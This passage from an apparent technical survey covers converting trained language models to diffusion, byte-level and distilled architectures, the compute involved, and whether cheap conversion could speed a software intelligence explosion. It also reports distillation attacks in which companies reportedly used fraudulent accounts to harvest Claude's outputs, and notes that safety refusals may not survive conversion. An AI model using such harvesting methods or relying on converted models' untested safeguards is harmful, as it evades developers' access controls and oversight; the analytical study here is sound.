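where x̃ is the text with its masks and t is the probability of masking a token, which the developer draws at random between 0 and 1. A text of N tokens has about t·N masked ones, so dividing by t gives each text roughly the same weight whether the model has to restore a few tokens or nearly all of them.

The old and new tasks also differ in which token each position predicts. In a next-token model, the vector at position i predicts token i + 1, while diffusion models normally predict the token at the masked position itself. Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, kept the old offset, so the vector at position i still predicts token i + 1 but can now use later tokens. They also relaxed the attention mask gradually, revealing future tokens at random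 until the model could attend to all of them. They converted GPT-2 models using about 30 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model using 60 to 65 billion. The converted models wrote fluent text, filled gaps in the middle of a passage and followed instructions.

Later work has changed both choices. *BYOD* (2026) drops the offset, freezes all the original weights and trains only low-rank updates to the query and value matrices. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) treats a next-token model as a diffusion model with a block size of one token, then increases the block size to 32 during training. With about 30 billion training tokens, this method gave higher average scores than random relaxation or an immediate switch for all three models tested, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and openPangu-7B.

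#### Dream 7B

In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 580 billion tokens with the diffusion loss. The natural comparison is LLaDA, a diffusion model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. The table gives the base models' scores from Ye and colleagues' tests.

| Test | Dream 7B (converted) | LLaDA 8B (from scratch) | Qwen2.5-7B (original) |
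|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.5 | 65.9 | 71.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.2 | 70.9 | 78.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.9 | 32.9 | 56.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 56.2 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| Sudoku | 81.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 |

Dream beats LLaDA on every test with a quarter of the training tokens, but that excludes the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5. With those included, Dream's weights were trained on about eight times as much text as LLaDA's. Both diffusion models do far better than Qwen2.5 at Sudoku, so that advantage probably comes from diffusion itself. On most of the other tests, Dream does slightly worse than Qwen2.5. Ye and colleagues don't report how Qwen2.5 would have scored after another 580 billion tokens of ordinary training.

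They tested whether the inherited weights help by training a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model twice on 200 billion tokens, once from Llama 3.2 1B and once from random weights. The converted model's loss was high at first because its tokens could now attend to later ones, but it stayed below the other model's loss throughout. The learning rate also mattered. Too high a rate quickly erased what the original model had learned, and too low a rate kept the model from learning the new task. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports a larger saving, with a converted model reaching a perplexity below 50 in 8,000 training steps and a reference model trained from scratch needing about 350,000. However, models reach a perplexity of 50 early in training, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the two would compare at the end.

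Another experiment suggests that the quality of the starting model matters more than how close its task is to the new one. *SDAR* (2025) builds the same kind of block-based diffusion model twice, once from a next-token model and once from an existing diffusion model. With 100 billion tokens for the conversion, the next-token start gave consistently better results. *SDAR* then converts models of up to 30 billion parameters with 50 billion tokens each. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) extends conversion to 100 billion total parameters and reports results competitive with the next-token originals.

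Dream fell behind Qwen2.5 after post-training. Its instruction-tuned version scored 39.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Qwen2.5's scored 75.5. Much of this gap may be due to Dream's lack of reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had gone through in addition to tuning on example answers.

#### The NVIDIA models of 2026

The strongest converted diffusion models among those compared here come from NVIDIA. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, started from Ministral3 base models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They continued ordinary next-token training for 1 trillion tokens, then trained on another 300 billion with both losses:

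L = L_next-token + 0.3 · L_diffusion

The model reads everything before the current block from left to right, as a transformer does, and lets tokens see each other in both directions only within the block. It can therefore reuse its KV cache for finished blocks, and the same weights can write text either way. After tuning on 45 billion tokens of example answers, the 8-billion-parameter model had these averages over ten tests of knowledge, programming, mathematics and following instructions:

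| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Ministral3-8B, the original's instruction-tuned version | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8 |
| LLaDA-8B | 37.2 |
| Dream 7B | 40.5 |
| SDAR-8B | 54.1 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, writing token by token | 63.6 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, writing by diffusion | 63.2 |

The five-point gain over Ministral3 comes from the extra training. In a control run, Fu and colleagues trained on the same number of tokens without the diffusion loss, and that model averaged 63.2. The diffusion loss barely changed the average, which is good evidence that a model can be converted to diffusion with almost no drop in quality. Two of the ten tests are AIME papers with 30 problems each, so a single problem moves the average by a third of a point, and smaller differences mean nothing. All the models answered without long reasoning, which would have given errors more room to build up.

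In trials with 25 billion tokens, also training on the old next-token task raised the diffusion mode's average on six programming and mathematics tests from 62.8 to 70.3. The trillion tokens of ordinary training beforehand had added 5.7 points, though part of that gain probably came from the additional data.

The converted model's main advantage is speed. In diffusion mode it writes 2.57 tokens per pass. Its fastest practical use still relies on the original next-token mode, which checks a block drafted in diffusion mode and keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement. On SPEED-Bench, a speed test, each cycle of drafting and checking took two passes and produced 6.8 tokens, or 3.4 per pass. Fu and colleagues report four times the throughput of Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark.

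Inherited weights help even when the diffusion process needs new parts. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) adds noise to vectors instead of masking tokens, and its model has an extra table of 16-dimensional embeddings and new projections that could not be copied from a transformer. The best results came from starting with a next-token model and keeping the next-token loss during training.

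### From tokens to bytes

A token-based model has no direct access to how its tokens are spelled. A byte-level model takes text as bytes, which have 256 possible values, with one or more bytes per character. This makes the input more than four times longer, so a plain transformer over bytes needs much more compute. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) converts the token-based Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model that avoids most of this extra compute by grouping the bytes inside the network.

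A small recurrent layer processes the bytes, and a boundary predictor divides them into patches. The vector of the last byte in each patch goes through the original transformer, which still does most of the computation. Four more recurrent layers turn its output into predictions for single bytes. The conversion keeps the transformer blocks and the original token embeddings, which supply extra information for each byte. The recurrent layers, the boundary predictor and the output head start from random weights.

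The patches should match the old tokens, because the transformer was trained on those. But where a token ends can depend on the text after it. A tokeniser may end a token after the r in "car!" but not after the r in "cards". Earlier byte-level models placed boundaries using past bytes only, so they couldn't reproduce this. When Bolmo processes a prompt, its boundary predictor also uses the next byte, and it quickly learned to match more than 99% of the old boundaries. During generation the next byte isn't available, so the model predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends there.

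Training had two stages. In the first, which took 9.8 billion tokens, the transformer stayed frozen and the new parts learned to imitate the old ones. The small encoder learned to produce vectors that, after four transformer layers, matched those from the old token embeddings. The decoder learned to give each patch the same probability that the original gave the corresponding token. For the token "cat", this means

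p(c) · p(a | c) · p(t and end of patch | ca) = p_old(cat)

Distillation normally needs a shared vocabulary, but Bolmo avoids this requirement by predicting the boundaries. In the second stage, the team trained all the weights on 39.3 billion tokens with an ordinary next-byte loss and the boundary loss.

| Category | Bolmo 7B (converted) | Olmo 3 7B (original) | BLT 7B (bytes, from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|
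| Spelling and characters | 75.1 | 56.0 | 49.3 |
| Code | 40.7 | 39.5 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 65.5 | 66.3 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 75.8 | 77.7 | 56.6 |
| Open questions | 70.9 | 72.4 | 68.4 |

Bolmo scores far higher than BLT, but it inherited Olmo 3's much more recent training data, so the comparison doesn't show that conversion gives a better byte-level model than training from scratch on the same data. Compared with Olmo 3, Bolmo lost 6.4 points in mathematics and at most two in the other categories. Minixhofer and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the same extra tokens and attribute most of the drop to the continued training, not to the change to bytes. Synthetic spelling exercises in the training mix contributed to the gain on character tasks, although Bolmo still beat the version of Olmo 3 that had also trained on them. On code,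 Bolmo solved more problems within 16 attempts but usually fewer on a single attempt.

The transformer inside Bolmo stayed close enough to Olmo 3 to accept later changes to Olmo 3's weights. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 that had gone through reinforcement learning on following instructions, subtracted the base weights and added the difference to Bolmo:

W_new = W_Bolmo + (W_Olmo, post-trained − W_Olmo, base)

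Bolmo's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, rose from 31.1 to 67.4 with no further training, compared with 66.9 for the post-trained Olmo 3. This works only if the post-trained layers still function with the base model's embeddings. Minixhofer and colleagues found that they usually do, but not always. When they do, a converted model can skip the post-training that Dream had to repeat.

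### Students that inherit no weights

If the new architecture shares no matrices with the transformer, or the developer cannot access the transformer's weights, the student starts from random weights. What it can learn depends on whether the teacher provides probabilities or only text.

Suppose the teacher gives the next word in some context as "sat" with probability 0.6, "lay" with 0.3 and "slept" with 0.1. A student that learns from probabilities gets all three numbers at once. A student that learns from text the teacher has written sees a single word, and on average the two students minimise the same quantity. If w is a word that the teacher draws from its own probabilities, the expected loss is

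E[−log p_S(w)] = −Σ_w p_T(w) · log p_S(w)

which is exactly the cross-entropy that the first student minimises. But the second student would have to meet the same context many times to learn that "lay" is three times as likely as "slept", and a context longer than a few words hardly ever recurs. Text therefore carries the same lesson with more noise, and the student needs more of it. A teacher can also give probabilities for any text, including the student's own, which is what on-policy distillation requires.

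In either case the student still needs a long training run because, unlike a converted model, it inherits no trained layers from the original. The teacher only makes each training token more informative.

The teacher also adds computation. Training a model on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading the text once, and with full probabilities the teacher has to read it as well. If the student has N_S active parameters and the teacher N_T, each token takes about

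6 · N_S + 2 · N_T

operations, compared with 6 · N_S in ordinary training. A teacher of the same size adds a third. A teacher ten times as large makes each token more than four times as expensive, so for the same compute the student sees less than a quarter as much text.

#### When a teacher is worth its compute

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for the student's loss L_S:

L_S = L_T + G · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

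L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the number of parameters in the student and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters in the brackets and exponents are constants that the researchers fitted to their runs. The factor G depends on how good the teacher is:

G = L_T^(−c0) · (1 + (L_T / (d1 · L̃_S))^(1/f1))^(−c1 · f1)

Here L̃_S is the loss that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c0, c1, d1 and f1 are further fitted constants.

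The expression in brackets has the same form as the scaling laws for ordinary training, in which each doubling of the data brings a smaller improvement. As the student's size and data grow without limit, the expression shrinks to zero, and the student's loss approaches L_T but never falls below it. A student large enough to beat its teacher through ordinary training must therefore do better without distillation once the budget is large enough.

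Consistent with this, the paper finds that when a teacher already exists, or when many students share one, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. A developer who has to train a teacher for a single student generally does better to train the student directly, much as Liew and colleagues found for upcycling.

A stronger teacher doesn't always help, because lowering L_T raises G. Write Δ for the gap L_S − L_T, and suppose that each 1% cut in the teacher's loss widens this gap by k%. The student then gains only while

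Δ / L_T < 1 / k

If k were 5, for example, a slightly stronger teacher would help a student whose loss is 10% above the teacher's and hurt one whose loss is 30% above it. A teacher can therefore be too strong for a student that is small or trained only briefly. The much larger teacher that Goldstein and colleagues used also had mixed effects, although their student started with inherited weights.

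The formula has no term for the student's architecture. It can't predict how much a design very different from the teacher's would lose.

#### When a convolutional network taught a transformer

In image classification, researchers have used an old architecture to teach a new one. Until about 2020, the best image classifiers were mostly convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the picture. Vision transformers could compete only after training on hundreds of millions of images. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone, in less than three days on one computer.

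"Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention" trained an 86-million-parameter transformer that classified 83.1% of the ImageNet test images correctly without a teacher. For distillation, it added one more learned vector, the distillation token, to the image patches in the transformer's input. This token takes part in attention like any other, and its output is trained to match the teacher's prediction, while a separate output is trained to predict the correct label. The method worked especially well with a convolutional teacher, presumably because convolutional networks have a built-in bias toward relating nearby pixels, which a transformer has to learn. The best distilled model reached 85.2%, and the strongest students were more accurate than their convolutional teacher.

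This shows that a student of a new design can surpass an older teacher, partly because it also learns from the correct labels. But the transformer was already competitive without the teacher, which added about two points at most, and each student was trained in full from random weights. A three-day run on one machine is practical, but the equivalent for a language model uses trillions of tokens, and the gain from the teacher would have to justify that.

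### What access to the old model each method needs

| Access | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Copy layers, match internal activations, add later post-training as Bolmo did, and compute probabilities for any text |
| Probabilities for any text | Train a student of any design with the KL loss, including on the student's own text |
| Generated text only | Train a student on the teacher's answers |

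Any conversion that reuses weights requires access to those weights (the top row), which a model's own developer has and anyone can get by downloading published weights. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly provide only text, so a developer can usually distill a competitor's best models only by training on their text output, the weakest form of distillation.

Even this access is now disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models, but said that competitors could use it to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. In a letter to a committee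 of the US House of Representatives the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also described Chinese companies getting around access restrictions through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers.

The reported 16 million exchanges contain little text compared with a pre-training run. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would total 32 billion tokens, a thousandth of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Flash. That text could improve an already pre-trained model, but it couldn't replace the pre-training. This fits OpenAI's description of a shift from copying the models' written reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and preference optimisation, which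 are mostly post-training tools.

These accusations come from companies with a commercial interest and don't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the claims. The practice isn't confined to Chinese companies. The article cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

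A model's owner can also make the model's text less useful for training a student. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the data harvested from Claude fell by around 90 to 99%. One measure was to restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate text that shows how the model reached an answer. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These restrictions don't cover text that has already left the company's control. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers have also been buying logs of conversations that other people had with the models through legitimate accounts.

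## How cheaply and quickly conversion could bring a new architecture to the frontier

Training a leading model from scratch takes months, so someone who invents a better architecture would normally need about that long to catch up with the best existing models. Conversion might remove the wait. The new design could start from the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) and overtake it within weeks, with little warning to anyone else. This argument for a sudden jump has four premises:

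1. Someone finds an architecture that is much better than those in use.
2. The weights of an existing frontier model carry over to it.
3. The conversion takes little compute and time.
4. The converted model then pulls ahead of the original.

Each of the four premises holds for some architectures, but a jump needs all four to hold for the same one. That is harder, because the conversions that took the fewest tokens were mostly those that changed the model least.

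### Better architectures and inherited weights

GLM-5 needed only about 23 billion tokens of training to adopt sparse attention because its layers still read the same stored tokens with the same matrices. The change made it faster but didn't raise its scores. Fully recurrent conversions change much more and lost several points on MMLU. Upcycling fits the premises best because it keeps the old function and adds capacity. But at equal computation per token, He and colleagues' converted model scored only 0.9 points higher than the dense one on MMLU.

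The largest past gains in language models don't look like conversions either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much compute newer algorithms save in reaching the same result. Its extrapolations suggest that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers, and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule. An LSTM has no query, key or value matrices that could be copied into a transformer, and the Chinchilla rule doesn't change the design of the layers, so there is nothing to convert.

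Both changes also save more as models get larger. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a separate case-by-case analysis, found that the most important advances tend to depend on compute, while those that work at any scale tend not to involve attention. If so, a small experiment can't settle whether a new attention mechanism is better. Conversion helps a little because it lets a developer try the mechanism in a large model without a full training run. However, a short conversion mainly tests whether the new layers preserve the old model's quality, not whether they would learn more from another ten trillion tokens of training.

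The argument also depends on someone having both the new architecture and a frontier model's weights. The companies that own the best closed models have those weights, but everyone else has to start from published ones. DeepSeek itself estimated that its V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. An outsider's new architecture would have to close that gap before it could pull ahead.

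### Compute and time for three budgets

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

C = 6 · N · D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Take a model with 50 billion active parameters, which puts it between GLM-5 and Ling-2.5-1T. Training it on 9 trillion tokens takes

6 · (50 × 10^9) · (9 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40% of the advertised peak of an NVIDIA H100. Together they do 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run takes 675,000 seconds, or 7.8 days. The table gives the same calculation for two other budgets and a smaller cluster, assuming a rent of $3 per chip-hour.

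| Tokens | Similar to | Operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | GLM-5's change to sparse attention | 6 × 10^21 | 4.2 hours | 25 minutes | $12,500 |
| 9 trillion | Ling-2.5-1T's further training | 2.7 × 10^24 | 78 days | 7.8 days | $5.6 million |
| 20 trillion | the original pre-training of the Ling 2.0 models | 6 × 10^24 | 174 days | 17 days | $12.5 million |

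The 25-minute estimate is too optimistic. GLM-5's indexer warm-up used 14 long texts per step, or 2.8 million tokens. At that batch size, 20 billion tokens need about 7,000 weight updates, which must run one after another, and 10,000 chips can't share 14 texts efficiently. If each update took ten seconds, the run would last about 20 hours. The formula also leaves out the extra computation that attention needs on long texts. Even so, a conversion of this kind could finish within days.

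The time conversion saves depends mostly on the size of the cluster. With 10,000 chips, a developer could pre-train this model from random weights in 17 days, so conversion could save at most 17 days. With 1,000 chips, the limit is nearly six months. Developers with the largest clusters therefore gain the least time, at least for a model of this size.

Frontier runs take longer than 17 days because companies train larger models on larger clusters. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, estimates that training a leading system takes about three months and that frontier models come one to two years apart. This suggests that pre-training was only a small part of the schedule in 2025.

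### What the calculation leaves out

These budgets, like Goldstein and colleagues' $2,000 estimate, cover one successful run by a team that already knows what to do. *Stuck on "A"* (Bao, 2026) gives an unusually full account of conversion experiments on a small model. Bao used a single rented GPU to replace 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B with Kimi Delta Attention, the linear attention in Kimi K3.

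The first two versions did not carry over the trained projection matrices, although Bao had believed they did. The third version no longer tried to copy them. Finding workable starting values for the gates required comparing six settings. Low-precision arithmetic rounded away small weight updates, so some weights were unchanged after 1,000 training steps. A bug in the cache made the model write nonsense from the second token on, which for a while looked like a training failure. Mistakes like these use few tokens but a lot of researchers' time. Bao also notes that training diverged when the HALO team tried to put the same layer into Qwen3 models, even at lower learning rates.

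#### Evaluation

A developer also has to find out what the conversion broke, which the usual training measures can miss. After 57 million tokens of distillation, Bao's model had a loss of 2.94 on held-out text, close to its teacher's 2.81. But it scored 28.8% on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test, compared with 50.6% for its teacher and 25% for guessing.

To find the cause, Bao wrote 161 multiple-choice questions and asked each one four times, moving the answers to different letters, so a model that follows the content should change its letter when the right answer moves. The converted model chose "A" 81% of the time and gave the same letter in all four versions of 106 questions. Another 8.2 million tokens of training, mostly on questions in this format, raised its C-Eval score to 41.3%. The model had therefore kept much of its knowledge but lost the link between an answer and its letter.

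This may also help explain why the recurrent models in earlier conversions lost so much on MMLU, which uses the same format. But the evidence comes from one very small model, and Bao repeatedly used C-Eval to choose between checkpoints, which tends to inflate the final score. That score was 41.8%, still 8.8 points below the teacher.

Bao also cites an example from Kostelec and Guo, in which a converted 7-billion-parameter model came within 0.2 points of its teacher when both rated ready-made answers, but was 20.8 points behind when both wrote their own.

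#### Post-training

Post-training takes far more compute than the shortest conversions. If it took 10% of the compute of the 20-trillion-token run above, a smaller share than DeepSeek used for V3.2, it would need 6 × 10^23 operations, a hundred times as many as the 20-billion-token conversion. Reinforcement learning is also harder to speed up with more chips, because the model has to write long answers token by token before it can learn from them. Bolmo could skip post-training only because its transformer layers had stayed very close to the original model's.

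### Pulling ahead of the original

A student that matched its teacher's probabilities perfectly would make the same mistakes, so a perfect conversion by distillation would yield a model as capable as the original and perhaps faster to run.

A student can outperform its teacher if it also learns from another source, as Touvron and colleagues' vision transformers did from the correct labels. A converted language model can learn from more text or from reinforcement learning, but so can the original, and in NVIDIA's control run for its diffusion model the original gained about as much. To pull ahead, the new architecture has to learn more from each additional token than the old one would.

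#### How much a better architecture needs the old weights

A simple model shows how these requirements conflict. Suppose that training the new architecture on one token is worth training the old one on m tokens. An old model that trained on D tokens then knows what the new architecture could learn from D/m. If the conversion uses c tokens just to get back to the old level, starting from the old weights saves

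D/m − c

tokens compared with training the new architecture to that level from scratch. Take D = 20 trillion and c = 1 trillion, about what Ring-flash-linear-2.0 needed. With m = 2, conversion saves 9 trillion tokens. With m = 5 it saves 3 trillion, and with m = 20 it saves nothing. With m = 100, training from scratch would reach the old level after 0.2 trillion tokens, well before the conversion was finished.

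Conversion is worthwhile when m is small, but the resulting lead is then modest. A dramatic jump needs a large m, and in that case the old weights contribute little. Suppose m = 2 and the developer can train on 9 trillion more tokens. Continuing with the old architecture brings the total to 29 trillion. Converting gives the equivalent of 20 + 2 · (9 − 1) = 36 trillion, and training from scratch gives 18 trillion. Conversion is the best choice, but it is equivalent to only 24% more data than continuing. By Liew and colleagues' fit for MoEs trained from scratch, that much extra data lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 3%.

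The model assumes that a converted model learns as quickly as a new one, which favors conversion, because upcycled models learned more slowly. However, c may be much smaller for an architecture close to the old one. With GLM-5's 23 billion tokens, conversion would still save something at m = 800. But sparse attention was meant to preserve quality with less compute, and nothing suggests that it raises m much above 1.

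### OpenAI Five's surgeries and rerun

OpenAI compared repeated conversion with training from scratch on OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of about 159 million parameters, mostly in a single LSTM layer, that learned by playing against itself. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019, while the game, the network's inputs and the network itself kept changing.

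After each major change, the team modified the trained network instead of starting again, a process they called surgery. They aimed for the new network to play as well as the old one, even if its layers had different sizes. Where the game and its inputs stayed the same, they required the new network to give the same action probabilities for every observation, as in Net2Net. They performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed. One surgery moved the network to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the world champions, Team OG. OpenAI Five won the match 2–0 on 13 April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

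The team then trained a second network, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final game version, architecture and settings:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Major surgeries | more than twenty | none |
| Compute, in petaFLOP/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Compute, in operations | about 6.7 × 10^22 | about 1.3 × 10^22 |

Rerun used about 20% of OpenAI Five's compute and won more than 98% of its games against the final version. It was still improving when the team stopped training. Berner and colleagues concluded that the repeatedly modified model had levelled off at a lower skill than a model trained from scratch could reach. They say Rerun took two months, but the dates they list, 18 May to 12 June 2019, span less than four weeks.

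Surgery was still a reasonable choice. The team roughly estimated that starting again after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. If each restart had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been 3,000 petaFLOP/s-days instead of 770. Rerun was also possible only because the long run had shown the team which settings worked.

The comparison is limited evidence about language models because OpenAI Five was a game-playing agent and the surgeries mostly enlarged layers and added inputs. The experiment also doesn't separate the harm done by surgery from the harm done by months of training with older settings and game versions. But upcycled models show the same pattern, leading early before models trained from scratch overtake them. A developer who converts a model to get a new architecture working quickly may still want to train the next model from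 scratch.

### Retraining in a software intelligence explosion

Retraining time matters most to people who expect AI systems to take over AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would find better algorithms, which would make them better researchers, and progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, progress might be much slower.

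Davidson starts with a simple theoretical estimate, in which he assumes that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To keep up, training runs also have to take half as long, which developers can achieve by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the most extreme scenarios, where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two and slows acceleration by much more.

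His second method is a simulation that starts with an AI system trained with 10^29 operations over 100 days. Without retraining, all compute goes into research and improvements take effect immediately. With retraining, half the compute goes into research and half into training. The table gives the number of months until the modelled software level becomes infinite, which represents reaching whatever limits exist.

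| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long in the 100-day case and about twice as long in the 30-day case. The simulation gives a larger slowdown than the theoretical estimate because it assumes that automation arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson concludes that retraining won't stop an explosion but makes one lasting less than ten months unlikely, unless training runs have already become much shorter or developers gain a lot from post-training and more efficient use of their models.

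Conversion that takes little compute would not move the world from the slower columns to the "no retraining" column, because the simulation already counts the first system's training toward every later one. After 60 days, the training half of the chips has done 3 × 10^28 operations, which count about double on average because the algorithms have improved. The simulation adds these to the original 10^29 and gets 1.6 × 10^29. It therefore assumes that old training carries over in full as the algorithms change. The remaining delay is the time needed for further training, which conversion can't remove. Davidson mentions a version by Ege Erdil in which each new model has to be trained from scratch.

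Retraining matters even less in a later Forethought model. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates many combinations of assumptions and puts the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year at 57% with retraining and 56% without it. In this model, training runs get shorter as progress speeds up and longer as it slows, so retraining dampens both the acceleration and the eventual slowdown.

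#### What faster models would contribute

Conversion could also help by making models faster to run. Several converted hybrids generate about twice as many tokens per second as their originals. A company could use the saved compute for longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning or more copies of the model, though the speedup alone doesn't make any single answer better.

Forethought estimates how much having more copies would speed up research once AI systems do all of it. Its median assumption is that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A conversion that doubled throughput would therefore speed up research by roughly a quarter, which is useful, but a developer can make the same switch only once. The paper does argue that a long series of such savings, from distillation, lower numerical precision and better caching as well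 as improved training, could be enough for software progress to accelerate.

#### Algorithms that need more compute

An intelligence explosion with fixed hardware could be held back if the best algorithms need ever more compute to work well. The key parameter in models of such an explosion, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Forethought uses a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

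Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that progress would have been half as fast without growing training compute. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block" the explosion. r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. However, the 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed hardware, from 3 to 1.7, so halving it may count the same problem twice. Replacing the earlier reduction with a halving would leave r at about 1.

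The 2026 article also describes a "paradigm tax". Current models have learned a lot about transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. An architecture newly invented by an AI system would have no such literature, so the system might be worse at working with its own invention than with the old design. A conversion recipe for that architecture would also have to be developed without examples, as Bao's partly was. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, and would be surprised if data problems of this kind made an explosion take more than twice as long.

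### A new kind of AI that doesn't need the old weights

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most radical case for a sudden jump, one that doesn't involve conversion. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of learning algorithm, more like the one in the human brain, that starts from random weights. He doesn't expect large language models to get there through any amount of scaling or post-training.

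His main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts out untrained, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome. Yet with that design unchanged, humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets. He infers that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists and that nobody has found it.

Byrnes's estimates are far more extreme than any in the conversion literature. He guesses that training a system to human level could take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022, on something like one consumer gaming GPU. He expects that getting from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. He thinks such systems are probably 5 to 25 years away.

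The weights of existing language models have no role in this scenario. They store what particular layers learned from predicting human text, and a different learning algorithm might not be able to use them. A new system could still learn from a language model's written output, but Byrnes thinks that imitating human text brings quick progress only up to roughly the limit of existing human knowledge. His preferred analogy is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned from scratch by playing against itself. In the simple model above, reusing an old model would also save little if m were 1,000, because the 20 trillion tokens behind it would be equivalent to 20 billion tokens of the new training, the smallest budget in the table.

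However, a less efficient version of the new algorithm would probably come first, and companies with large clusters could make it useful long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. They might also combine it with language models or with training on human text, which would bring useful results earlier and make progress more gradual. If cheap conversion worked for the new design, it would make this combination easier and could make a jump less sudden. Chess and Go programs also took years to pass through the human range, although AlphaZero did so quickly.

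Byrnes answers that the new algorithm would do nothing impressive until nearly all its parts were in place. Gradual progress would require something that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he can't think of what that would be. One candidate is inefficiency, since early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as the human brain, and closing that gap could take years.

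Byrnes also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where a large profit was available all along. His few counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He doesn't argue for his belief that language models won't reach superintelligence, and he defends his compute estimate in another essay. Evidence about conversion can't show whether his scenario is right, because the scenario doesn't depend on conversion. That evidence does weaken the idea that a jump could come from a modified language model at almost no cost.

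### Whether safety training survives

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and test them for dangerous abilities before release. If conversion took only days, they would need to know whether the old training and test results still applied to the new model. Nobody seems to have published results from running the same safety tests on a model before and after conversion.

Bao claims that "persona alignment" survives conversion, but the experiment doesn't test this. The original was a base model without safety training, and Bao taught the model its digital assistant persona after conversion. C-Eval scores were about the same before (41.3%) and after (41.8%) this training, so the experiment shows that a converted model can accept new training without losing much. Bao also lists unstable refusals as a limitation, meaning the model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on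 another.

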